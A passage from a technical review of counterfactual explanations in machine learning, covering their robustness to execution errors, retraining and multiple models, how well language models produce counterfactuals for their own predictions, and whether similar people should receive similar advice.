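For their experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1, used errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and set a target of 35 per cent. These are the averages for neural networks, with cost as the sum of absolute changes:

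| Data | Gradient search: invalidation | Gradient search: cost | PROBE: invalidation | PROBE: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50% | 0.30 | 35% | 1.43 |
| Bail (COMPAS) | 46% | 0.20 | 33% | 0.80 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 43% | 0.26 | 25% | 0.47 |

PROBE met the target on average, but its counterfactuals changed the inputs about two to five times as much. Much of that increase may have been avoidable. For logistic regression on the census data, where the formula is exact, PROBE lowered the invalidation rate from 46 to 34 per cent and raised the sum of absolute feature changes from 0.62 to 1.56. With a straight boundary, that improvement requires only about 0.03 of extra distance, which adds at most 0.12 to the sum across 14 features. The rest of the increase must have come from the search itself or from limits on which features it could change.

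An average can also meet the target while many individual counterfactuals miss it. Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, found that PROBE's counterfactuals frequently exceeded the rate the user had asked for. Their own method, CROCO, works with an upper bound. If the classifier approves whenever the probability of approval is above 0.5, then at every refused point the probability of refusal is at least 0.5. The share of refused points can therefore be at most twice the average probability of refusal. CROCO estimates that average, p, from n random errors and adds an allowance u for sampling error:

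invalidation rate ≤ 2(p + u), with probability at least 1 − e^(−2u²n)

Guyomard and colleagues used 500 samples and an allowance of 0.1, so the bound holds with a probability above 99.99 per cent. At these settings it can't fall below 20 per cent, but they set targets as low as 5 per cent. Lowering the minimum to 5 per cent with the same confidence would take 8,000 samples. The bound can also be far too high. If the network gives approval a probability of 80 per cent everywhere near x', none of those points leads to refusal, but the bound is 60 per cent.

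In practice, CROCO's actual invalidation rates were typically below the target and never above the bound. On Give Me Some Credit, its counterfactuals were invalidated less often than PROBE's and required smaller changes to the input at every noise level. The same was true on the bail data, except at the lowest noise level. CROCO also works with any distribution of errors, whereas PROBE's formula assumes a normal one.

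### The worst possible error

Even when the invalidation rate is low, a particular small error can still lead to refusal. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) require the recommended change to work despite every error up to a given size. In their example, a bank promises a loan to someone if they increase their savings, but the person's working hours fall slightly before they do so. The recommended change stays fixed while the person's starting point moves. When features don't affect one another, moving the starting point has the same effect as an equal error in the counterfactual.

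They prove that the easiest valid change always fails under some error, however small the errors are. If it still worked when the applicant fell slightly short, a slightly smaller change would also be valid and take less effort, so the first change couldn't have been the easiest. The proof assumes only that larger changes take more effort, that people can make part of a change, and that any causal relations between features have a standard form in which background factors are added.

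With a linear classifier, the explainer can allow for small errors by raising the threshold and then searching as usual. To tolerate any Euclidean error up to 0.1 under the loan rule, it has to aim for a score of 4 + 0.1 × √5 ≈ 4.22. If a change in income causes an equal change in savings, the target rises to 4.32, because an unexpected drop in income lowers the score both directly and through savings.

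For networks, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use two nested searches. The inner one looks for the error that most damages the current advice, and the outer one adjusts the advice to withstand it. The inner search can miss the worst error, so the result isn't guaranteed to withstand every error. They tested the final advice by attacking it on four real datasets and one partly artificial one, with features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Errors between 0.000001 and 0.01 were enough to invalidate ordinary advice, which seeks the smallest change. The strengthened advice for networks withstood errors of 0.001 and 0.01, but some of it failed at 0.1, which on the census data corresponds to 1.36 years of age.

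Sometimes no advice works for every possible error. If a classifier approves only incomes from 0.2 to 0.25, everyone can reach that range, but an error of 0.03 in one direction or the other will move any point out of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also object that robust advice puts the whole burden on the applicant, who has to make a larger change. They therefore train the classifier to behave almost linearly near the data and to depend more on features people can change. This made robust advice available to more people. The lender now takes on part of the burden through any loss of accuracy, which was up to 3 per cent on two of the five datasets and zero on the other three.

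### Features to change and features to keep

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, distinguish errors in the features that a counterfactual changes from errors in the features it leaves unchanged. An applicant who saves too little can keep saving, because the extra change goes in the same direction as the original one. But if the advice assumes that inflation stays the same and it rises, the applicant may have no way to reach the counterfactual.

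Virgolin and Fracaros listed plausible errors for individual features in five datasets. For example, savings might end up 10 per cent above or below the plan, and an inmate might be up to two years older by the time a court reconsiders their case. Errors in the changed features are easy to plan for, because the explainer only has to add the largest likely shortfall to the change each candidate requires. Errors in the unchanged features are harder, since a moderate error can invalidate a counterfactual that stays valid under a larger one. To check for these, they tested 64 random errors per candidate, which usually helped but made little difference on credit risk data.

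Ordinary searches rarely found counterfactuals suited to both kinds of error. For neural networks, they found the same counterfactual as a search that allowed for both in 69 per cent of cases on housing data, 38 per cent on factory productivity data and 6 per cent or fewer on the other three datasets.

Virgolin and Fracaros report that recovering from errors typically raised the total cost to between five and ten times the planned cost, and to more than a hundred times on census income data. The largest figures are hard to reconcile with their cost measure. The measure includes a fixed amount for every feature changed, so correcting features that the counterfactual had already changed can at most triple the total, unless an error exceeds a feature's entire range. Before any error occurred, counterfactuals that planned for errors had between one and seven times the cost of ordinary ones. How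 worthwhile that is depends on how likely the errors are and whether the person could recover from them.

### What retraining does to counterfactuals

Retraining moves the decision boundary while the applicant's features stay the same. If a slight shift were equally likely in either direction, about half of the counterfactuals on the boundary would fail. Black and colleagues found that the failure rate for neural networks can be much higher.

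They used six datasets on credit, medicine and brain activity, and networks with one to three hidden layers. For each dataset, they trained a base network and computed counterfactuals for it with five methods. They then trained 100 more networks from the same starting weights, each with one training example removed, and another 100 on all the data, changing only the random seed. Here the invalidation rate is the share of retrained networks, rather than of execution errors, that invalidate a counterfactual.

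The highest failure rate was 94 per cent, on brain recordings used to detect seizures, both when one training example was left out and when the seed was changed. These counterfactuals came from projected gradient descent, an attack that searches a small ball around the input and enlarges it until the class changes. A rate so far above half suggests that the search found places where the base network was unusual, like the isolated pocket of approvals that vanishes when a lender retrains its model. On the fetal heart recordings, the same method's counterfactuals failed only 4 per cent of the time with one example missing and 9 per cent with a new seed.

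Counterfactuals usually failed more often when the model was retrained with a new random seed than when it was retrained without one of its training examples. On Taiwanese credit data, counterfactuals chosen to minimise the sum of absolute changes failed in 78 per cent of cases after the seed changed and in 30 per cent after an example was removed. A lender could therefore keep the same data and policy, retrain with a different seed, and make most of its earlier advice wrong.

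### Why a more costly counterfactual is not always safer

Earlier research suggested choosing counterfactuals further from the input. Black and colleagues tested this by regressing counterfactuals' invalidation rates on their distance from the input. Distance explained at most 17 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.17), and no more than 6 per cent on five of the six datasets. On the Taiwanese data, counterfactuals found by projected gradient descent were about half as far from the input as those found by searching for the smallest sum of changes (0.75 against 1.56), and they failed less than a third as often with new seeds.

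A weak link doesn't by itself show that networks differ from linear classifiers, because the regression compares different people. Under the loan rule, the applicant at (1, 1) must move 0.45 to reach the boundary, where the invalidation rate under execution errors is 50 per cent. An applicant at (1.9, 0.1) can move 0.2 and end up 0.155 past the boundary, which lowers the rate to 6 per cent. The total distance moved includes the distance to the boundary, but only the distance past it protects against errors.

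Networks add a second problem, which affects even a single applicant. Suppose a network computes the score 0.5 − ReLU(a − 2.5) − ReLU(2.5 − a), where a is income, and the lender approves scores of at least 0. It approves incomes between 2 and 3. For an applicant at 1.5, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 2, and 2.5 is safer because it lies 0.5 from either boundary. An income of 2.9 is even farther from the applicant, but it is only 0.1 from the upper boundary. Black and colleagues prove that in any network with one hidden layer, if two pieces of the boundary satisfy certain conditions, moving a counterfactual away from one piece can bring it right up to the other. Their full proof assumes that the pieces are at right angles, and other angles require a further condition.

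### Confidence and smoothness

Black and colleagues look for safety in two other properties, the network's confidence in the counterfactual and its Lipschitz constant nearby. A simple case shows why both matter. Let the network's raw output be w·h(x) + b, where h(x) is the output of all the layers before the last. Suppose retraining changes only w, by at most Δ in Euclidean distance. The output at the counterfactual then falls by at most Δ‖h(x')‖, so the counterfactual stays valid if:

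w·h(x') + b > Δ‖h(x')‖

Higher confidence makes the left-hand side larger. A small Lipschitz constant K for h limits the right-hand side, because ‖h(x')‖ can exceed ‖h(0)‖ by at most K‖x'‖.

Their theorem instead bounds how much the average slope of the network's output around the counterfactual can change when the last layer changes. The bound is K times the sum of two terms. The first term shrinks as confidence rises, because the curve that converts raw outputs to probabilities flattens. The second is always at least half the length of w, even if retraining changes no weights. The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer confident points in smooth regions, but it covers only changes to the last layer and doesn't bound the invalidation rate.

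*Stable Neighbor Search* puts the idea into practice:

1. Start from a counterfactual that another method has found.
2. Take ten points on the straight line from the all-zeros input to the current candidate, and average the network's probability of the desired class over them.
3. Move the candidate to increase this average, for 200 steps, while staying within a fixed distance of the starting counterfactual and in the same class.

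A high average means the probability rises early along the line and stays high, which favours both confidence and a gentle slope. Black and colleagues chose this average because optimising the slope directly would require second derivatives, which take too much computation. But the all-zeros input means different things in different datasets. In the German credit data, they scaled each feature so that zero is its average, while in the home credit data zero is the minimum. Rescaling the features could therefore change the advice a person gets, even if it doesn't change the classifier's decisions.

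The table shows the method's results when it started from counterfactuals that another search had found by minimising Euclidean distance. HELOC is a dataset of applications for home equity credit lines.

| Data | Invalidation, one example removed | Invalidation, new seed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36% → 0% | 56% → 6% | 4.49 → 6.23 |
| Seizures | 64% → 2% | 77% → 13% | 8.23 → 9.60 |
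| Fetal heart recordings | 48% → 0% | 49% → 0% | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Warfarin dosing | 35% → 0% | 30% → 0% | 0.54 → 0.90 |
| HELOC | 55% → 0% | 61% → 0% | 0.11 → 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 2.65 → 4.68 |

The gains are large on every dataset, but the counterfactuals also end up farther from the original input. The increase ranges from 17 per cent of the original distance on the seizure data to more than fourteen times the original distance on HELOC. Stable Neighbor Search has no penalty for distance. On HELOC it could move up to 1.68 from its starting point, and the average distance from the input rose by 1.60, so it seems to have moved nearly as far as it was allowed. A smaller limit might have given much of the same protection while keeping the counterfactuals closer to the input.

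The starting costs were not true minimums either. On German credit, projected gradient descent found counterfactuals at an average cost of 1.02. Applying Stable Neighbor Search to these raised the cost to 3.03, still below the supposedly minimal 4.49. The results were also far more reliable, with an invalidation rate of 12 per cent with new seeds. The averages cover slightly different people, since the two searches found counterfactuals for 90 and 84 per cent of inputs respectively.

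### When several models are in use

A lender may also have several equally accurate models. Suppose one requires 2a + b ≥ 4 and another requires a + 2b ≥ 4, so both reject an applicant at (1, 1). The first model's nearest counterfactual is (1.4, 1.2), which the second rejects because it scores only 3.8. The second model's nearest counterfactual, (1.2, 1.4), likewise fails under the first. But (4/3, 4/3) satisfies both models and is 0.47 from the applicant, compared with 0.45 for either model's nearest counterfactual. Satisfying several models can therefore require little extra change when their approval regions overlap near the applicant.

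Finding a counterfactual that is valid across several models is harder when the models disagree about the original decision. A majority vote settles the decision, but a counterfactual for the vote need not be valid for every model in it. Jiang and colleagues describe selecting the models and the counterfactuals together. The selected models must agree on the applicant's class, and each selected counterfactual must be valid for all of them. Ideally, more than one model remains and their decision matches the majority's. This last condition can conflict with the others, because the models that share valid counterfactuals may be in the minority. The lender would then have to choose between the more common decision and the one it can explain more consistently.

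### What guarantees against retraining assume

Black and colleagues averaged their results over networks they had trained. Other methods offer guarantees about networks that haven't been trained yet, so those guarantees depend on assumptions about how the new network will differ from the current one.

| Approach | Assumption about the new model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case weight bound | Same architecture, with weight changes below a fixed limit | Valid for every such model |
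| Natural model change | Similar behaviour near the input, with no limit on weight changes | Valid with high probability |
| Random retraining (BetaRCE) | Drawn from a known family of retrained models | Valid for a chosen share of the family, at a chosen confidence |
| Consensus of models (CROCE) | Resembles a sample of retrained models | None |

A 2023 method by Jiang and other researchers takes the first approach. According to a survey by Jiang and colleagues, it uses an exact search to check whether any permitted change to the weights would invalidate the counterfactual. If one would, the explainer looks for a counterfactual with a higher score and checks again. Under the loan rule, a counterfactual that passes this check requires a larger change to the input. If both weights may fall by 0.1 and the threshold may rise by 0.1, the counterfactual must satisfy the worst case, 1.9a + 0.9b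 ≥ 4.1. The nearest point that does so is 0.62 from the original input, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary counterfactual.

This is the strongest guarantee of the four, but the size of a weight change is a poor measure of how much a network's behavior has changed. Swapping the two neurons in the network ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) moves its weights by 3.2 in Euclidean distance but leaves its function unchanged. A network trained from a new seed may likewise have very different weights but make nearly the same decisions. Limits on weight changes therefore suit small updates to an existing model better than training from scratch.

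Hamman et al. (2023) drop the limit on the weights and assume that the new model behaves much like the old one around the input. Their method samples points near the counterfactual and requires their scores to be high and similar. It needs only the model's predictions and comes with a probabilistic guarantee. But nobody can check the assumption when the applicant receives the advice, because the new model doesn't exist yet.

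Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (April 2026) sample possible future models instead. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, they train 40 models on random resamples of the data and average their predicted probabilities for each training example. They then train a normalizing flow, a generative model that can calculate how common an input is, to learn which inputs occur at each level of this consensus. Their explainer, CROCE, searches for a small change that gives an input sufficiently common at a consensus of at least γ. Users can change γ without retraining the flow.

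The paper's abstract calls γ the minimum fraction of models that should agree, but the method uses the models' mean probability instead. If six of ten models give approval a probability of 1 and the other four give it 0.25, the mean is 0.7 but only 60 per cent of the models approve. If all ten give it 0.7, the mean is the same but every model approves.

The tests used two kinds of new model. Some trained on the original data plus a sample of new data, and others only on a sample of new data, which is a harder test. These are the results for neural networks on HELOC, with cost as the sum of absolute changes:

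| Explainer | Still valid, new data added | Still valid, new data only | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF (no protection against retraining) | 79.5% | 65.4% | 1.79 |
| BetaRCE | 92.7% | 79.2% | 1.86 |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 98.5% | 92.9% | 2.20 |
| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 3.25 |

Kostrzewa and colleagues set BetaRCE's formal guarantee to require validity for 90 per cent of retrained models, but it reached only 79.2 per cent in the harder test, probably because those models differed more from the original than the guarantee allows for. CROCE has no guarantee and did better, at a higher cost. Its 40 models and the test models all came from resampling data with the same distribution, so the tests don't show how well its advice would hold up if the lender changed the network's architecture or a recession changed who repays their loans.

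## Language models asked for their own counterfactuals

The explainers described so far are separate programs that search for a counterfactual. When the classifier is a large language model, a neural network that replies to text with text, a user can ask it for a counterfactual directly. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to differ for a low-risk prediction, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. However plausible the reply sounds, nothing guarantees that the model would predict low risk at 110.

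### Testing the reply in a fresh context

The usual test has three steps:

1. Give the model an input and record the class it predicts.
2. Ask for a changed version, often with as few changes as possible, that it would put in a different class.
3. Start a new conversation, give the model the changed version and see whether it predicts the new class.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, applied this check to three kinds of explanation and found that the results depended on the model and the task. In sentiment classification, counterfactuals were the most faithful kind for Llama 2, but not for Mistral or Falcon 40B.

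The new conversation matters because a language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including earlier messages. If those messages include the request "change this so that your answer becomes 25", the model can answer 25 by copying. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the third step both in a new conversation and with the earlier conversation still present, using seven open models of 7 to 70 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, at most 13 per cent of each model's counterfactuals were valid in a new conversation, compared with 17 to 86 per cent when the earlier conversation was present. On decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, the earlier conversation lowered validity for five of the seven models. Testing in the same conversation can therefore overstate or understate validity.

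In one of the mathematics problems, a parcel starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles, so its final weight is 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, Llama 3.1 70B changed the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have made 25 correct. The models had to answer without writing out their working, so the low validity on these problems may partly reflect poor arithmetic.

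### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

It is hard to tell whether a valid counterfactual for a text is also the nearest one, because there are too many possible texts to check. Mayne and colleagues avoided this by using small tables. In their house price task, a model uses a house's floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it costs more than $1.5 million. They collected the model's prediction for all 1,600 permitted combinations of these features, which gave them its whole decision boundary and the nearest counterfactual for each house. They did the same for income, predicted from age and education (1,920 combinations), and for heart disease, predicted from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936).

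They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over all the features. Adding 500 square feet to a house moves it a distance of 0.013, and adding a bathroom moves it 0.083. The *excess distance* of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original input minus that of the nearest valid counterfactual.

The experiment tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. One prompt requested only a counterfactual, while the other requested the smallest change that would alter the prediction and explained how to calculate the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models.

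| Task and request | Valid | Excess distance, if valid | Exactly the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, any change | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income, smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House price, any change | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House price, smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease, any change | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease, smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

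Without the instruction to keep the change small, the models nearly always changed the prediction as asked, but they altered the input far more than necessary. When o3 had to raise a prediction above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the table 46 per cent of the time. Like recommending (2, 2) to every loan applicant, this answer is consistent but shows almost nothing about where the decision changes.

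With the instruction, most changes were too small to alter the prediction. The excess distances in these rows are low partly because they exclude these failures. A small change succeeds only if the input was already near the boundary, and then it can't overshoot by much. Still, just over half of the valid counterfactuals were the nearest ones.

Mayne and colleagues tried 20 wordings of each request on Llama 3.3 70B, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal, so the failures weren't due to a poor choice of wording.

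### Text, model size and newer models

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got much better results on text. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits on two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "An animal is running outside" follows from a sentence about a dog chasing a ball across a field, but "A cat is running outside" does not. For seven of the models, the table shows how often the edit changed the model's own prediction.

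| Model (billions of weights) | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 | 3% | 22% |
| Llama, 8 | 80% | 65% |
| Llama, 70 | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen, 1.5 | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen, 7 | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen, 32 | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen, 72 | 94% | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds an average of 12 percentage points to validity. Most of the gain comes from the smaller models, and Qwen's validity barely changes between 32 and 72 billion weights.

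Both studies tested Llama models with 70 billion weights. The models' minimal edits were valid for 82 to 87 per cent of the texts but only 10 to 25 per cent of the table records. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. A model needs only ordinary knowledge of English to change "dull" to "engaging", which takes a review well past the boundary. To edit a house's record so that its predicted price falls just below $1.5 million, the model must know where its own predictions change. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edited text was to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so their models may also have changed more than necessary.

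Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results fit this reading. On one-sentence film reviews, the four larger models they tested produced valid counterfactuals 92 to 99 per cent of the time, but the valid ones changed 42 to 72 per cent of the text. They also asked each model to list the words behind its decision and then alter only those, as little as possible. For Llama 3.3 70B on the decisions about people, this reduced the average edit from 30 to 11 per cent of the text, but also reduced validity from 90 to 47 per cent. The trade-off did not appear on every task. When Kalyvas and colleagues tried a similar two-stage request, the edits usually became smaller, while validity rose in 11 of 20 comparisons and fell in 9.

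The studies seem to disagree about whether larger models do better. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their main results mostly show the opposite, with the larger model of each pair doing better in 12 of 18 comparisons, worse in 5 and equally well in 1. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship with general ability and no benefit from longer reasoning, although o3 had the highest validity, 40 per cent, when models were asked for the smallest change on house prices. The results suggest that very small models fail at the basic task, while above a moderate size the difficulty of locating the boundary matters more. They provide little evidence about the best current models, because even Kalyvas and colleagues, writing in 2026, used models released in 2024.

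### A counterfactual of a counterfactual

A simpler test can expose excessive changes without a complete table of predictions. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, give an explainer its own output and ask for another counterfactual. Suppose the explainer turns a positive review x into a negative one, E(x). The original review is then a valid counterfactual for E(x), and undoing the edit costs exactly as much as making it. If the explainer's route back to "positive" costs more than that, it has missed a cheaper answer. The measure is:

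inconsistency at x = max(0, d(E(x), E(E(x))) − d(x, E(x)))

The explainer doesn't have to return to x itself. It only has to get back to the original class at no greater cost.

A positive inconsistency proves that a change wasn't minimal, but an inconsistency of zero doesn't prove that the changes were minimal, as the loan rule shows. Suppose an explainer moves the applicant from (1, 1) to (2, 2), a distance of 2 by the sum of absolute changes. When then asked for a refused application, it returns (0, 0), a distance of 4. The inconsistency is 2, which proves that the second change was larger than necessary. If it had returned (1, 1) instead, the inconsistency would have been zero. The first change would still have been four times as large as needed, because (1.5, 1) is only 0.5 away from (1, 1). An explainer that makes its first change too large also makes the test easier for its second change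 to pass.

Filandrianos and colleagues tested three text editors. MiCE fills in gaps under the classifier's guidance, Polyjuice makes general edits without consulting the classifier, and TextFooler is an attack that replaces influential words with synonyms. The figures show how many more words, on average, the return edit changed than the first edit.

| Editor | Film reviews: extra words | Film reviews: first edits that were valid | Newsgroup posts: extra words |
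|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86 | 100% | 11.11 |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 87% | 0.99 |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 62% | 0.04 |

Polyjuice did badly on the film reviews because it often deleted most of the text. TextFooler's near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because in 38 per cent of cases its first edit left the class unchanged. In those cases the original review wasn't a valid counterfactual for the edited one, so the test had no benchmark. MiCE's score on the newsgroup posts has a different problem. MiCE has to target one of 20 classes, and if that isn't the original class, the original post is not a valid answer.

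Further rounds of editing can reveal more. On film reviews, MiCE needed little extra editing to return to the original class, but its next edit away from that class changed about 11 more words than the return had. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that leftover phrases from the original review make the classifier return to its original prediction. For example, MiCE left phrases of praise in one review that it was supposed to make negative.

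This test would also suit language models that explain their own predictions, since it needs only a measure of distance and a few extra requests. For example, suppose a mid-sized house is about 0.5 from the largest house in the table. If a model first recommended the largest house and then, when asked to go back below $1.5 million, recommended the smallest, the return distance would be 1. The inconsistency, about 0.5, is the difference between the two distances, and it would show that the model had overshot without anyone having to collect 1,600 predictions.

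### Rewording the input

A paraphrase is a demanding test of input consistency because it changes only the wording. Two descriptions that give the same facts about a house should lead to the same advice.

Mayne and colleagues came close to testing this. They wrote 50 versions of the income question and had Llama 3.3 70B answer each one for every combination of age and education. The predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the decision boundary, and 91.4 per cent of the originally invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 versions. So a shifting boundary doesn't explain most of the failures. But a minimal counterfactual lies at the boundary, often inside that unstable band, so rewording the question may make even a correct one invalid.

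This experiment changed the question after the model had already given its counterfactual. To test input consistency, researchers would have to reword the input before asking for each counterfactual, then compare the results. Mayne et al., Kalyvas et al. and Dehghanighobadi et al. did not do this. Counterfactuals for table records are easy to compare because their values either match or don't. With free text, the counterfactual of a paraphrase will keep the paraphrase's wording, so it makes more sense to compare which facts or opinions the model changed.

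The comparison also needs a baseline, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Some of the variation between paraphrases would therefore appear without rewording, and repeated runs on one wording would show how much. *Compared to What?* (2026) judges whether an edit matters by comparing it with paraphrases that change a similar share of the words. If a counterfactual changes a tenth of a text and alters the prediction, but meaning-preserving paraphrases that change as many words alter it just as often, the content of the edit explains little.

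Other kinds of self-report do change with irrelevant framing. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), four models rated how aversive their situation was. The ratings fell after the models called a tool labelled as resetting their state, though their functional state had not changed. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating fell from 4.00 to 2.55 by the next step. This result is a reason to check whether paraphrasing changes counterfactuals, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing does.

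### Lack of self-knowledge or failure to search

A model could fail to find the nearest counterfactual because it can't predict its own answers, or because it can predict them but doesn't try enough candidates. Mayne and colleagues tested some of the abilities the task requires. The three models trained to reason before answering correctly identified which of four houses was closest to a given one 98 to 100 per cent of the time, so difficulty with the distance measure can't explain their failures.

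The models' written reasoning suggests that they search poorly. In 30 examples from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It relied on general facts, such as the link between more bathrooms and a usually higher price, and often wrote as though another model had made the decision. The researchers then told it to propose a change, predict its own answer, adjust the change and repeat for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

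That result seems to favour the explanation that the model lacks self-knowledge, and Mayne and colleagues add that the predictions were often wrong. But the instructions didn't guarantee a thorough search. In their printed example, the model compares the distances of four possible changes to a 10,000-square-foot house. It then predicts its answer only for the smallest change, a reduction to 9,500 square feet, and accepts that change. The experiment also used one model and one task. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the limit is fundamental, and note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

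Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found evidence of some self-knowledge in 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question about a person or a moral dilemma and explained its answer in ordinary prose. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

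(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, for example, it achieves 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27 per cent of the possible gain. The models' explanations achieved between 11 and 37 per cent. They were also more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. A stronger model should be at least as good at explaining the general facts of the case, so this advantage suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

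That information is incomplete. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five of the predicting models. Explaining that age matters to a prediction is also much easier than giving the exact age at which the prediction changes, which a minimal counterfactual requires. Both results can therefore be true, because models may have some information about which features affect their predictions without having enough to locate their decision boundaries.

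Two experiments could better distinguish between the explanations. In one, a program would do the searching. It would ask the model to predict, for each of the 1,600 houses, what it would answer in a fresh conversation, and then pick the nearest house with the desired predicted answer. If these counterfactuals were valid and minimal, the model had the self-knowledge and had failed to search. The request would have to ask for a prediction about a separate conversation, since asking for the price would only run the classifier again. As a control, a second model should also predict the first model's answers, because general knowledge of house prices will be enough to get many of them right.

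The other experiment would let the model test candidates on fresh copies of itself, which would supply knowledge of its answers but leave the search to the model. If only the floor area may change, there are 20 permitted sizes. A model whose answer switches once along that range could find the switch in at most five tests by repeatedly halving the interval. If it succeeded with these tests and failed without them, the failure would be due to a lack of knowledge about its own boundary rather than poor search.

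## Whether similar inputs should receive similar counterfactuals

Rewording a description leaves its facts unchanged, so both wordings should lead to the same advice. It is less obvious that two similar people should receive matching advice, because their facts differ, even if only slightly. The two main reasons researchers give for matching advice are that people treat explanations as justifications and that fairness requires treating similar people similarly.

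### Two arguments for consistency

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, supplies the premises of the argument from justification:

1. When an institution turns down a request, such as one for more credit, the person is likely to take the explanation as a justification.
2. A justification should rest on real patterns, for example that people in certain circumstances tend to repay their loans.
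3. Real patterns seldom change between almost identical cases.
4. So if almost identical people get very different explanations, we have reason to doubt that the explanations justify the decisions.

Jiang and colleagues cite Hancox-Li in support of input consistency, but the argument fits counterfactuals less well than other explanations. Hancox-Li mainly discusses equally accurate models that yield different explanations, and the evidence on small input changes comes from LIME and Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature mattered. If one person is told that income mattered most and a near-identical person is told that savings did, it is hard to see how both explanations could be right. But two different counterfactuals can both be true of both people. Hancox-Li also accepts that robustness may not matter when an explanation only has to describe the model.

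The argument from fairness starts from a principle that Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists formalised in 2012, that similar individuals deserve similar treatment. For a classifier's decisions, Artelt and colleagues write it as:

if d(x, y) ≤ ε₁, then Δ(h(x), h(y)) ≤ ε₂

Here d measures how different two people are, Δ measures how different their decisions are, and ε₁ and ε₂ are thresholds. Artelt and colleagues extend the principle from decisions to explanations, because a counterfactual tells people what to do next. They conclude that robustness and individual fairness are "basically the same" for counterfactuals, and treat higher local instability as greater unfairness. This assumes that treating people similarly means giving them similar counterfactuals, rather than requiring similar effort from them.

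### Different advice and unequal advice

Suppose again that a lender approves anyone whose income or savings reach 1. Ana has an income of 0.51 and savings of 0.50, while Ben has an income of 0.50 and savings of 0.51. Ana's nearest counterfactual is to earn 0.49 more, and Ben's is to save 0.49 more. Carl has an income of 0.51 and savings of 0.49, so he also needs to earn only 0.49 more. But the explainer's search stops at a poor local optimum in his case, and it returns a counterfactual in which he earns 0.89 more.

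| | Ana and Ben | Ana and Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Earn more; save more | Both earn more |
| Costs | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.89 |
| Distance between counterfactuals | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Distance between recommended changes | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Difference in cost | 0 | 0.40 |

Ben has little to complain about. He and Ana have the same score and the same decision, and they need changes of the same size. If he would rather earn more than save more, an extra 0.50 of income will also get him the loan. Carl has reason to complain, because the explainer gives him a counterfactual that requires almost twice as large a change as Ana's, and nothing in the classifier justifies the difference.

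Both distances in the table are nevertheless larger for Ana and Ben. In Artelt and colleagues' own example of unfairness, one of two similar people needs far greater changes, as Carl does, but their measure compares counterfactuals rather than costs. The difference in cost identifies the right pair. Another test is whether either person could reach the other's counterfactual at a lower cost than their own. Carl could reach Ana's at a cost of 0.49 instead of 0.89, while neither Ana nor Ben would gain from a swap. Neither test detects an explainer that recommends needlessly large changes to everyone, for instance by sending all applicants to the same distant point.

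The distance between counterfactuals still gives useful protection. For any explainer E and any two inputs x and y, the triangle inequality gives:

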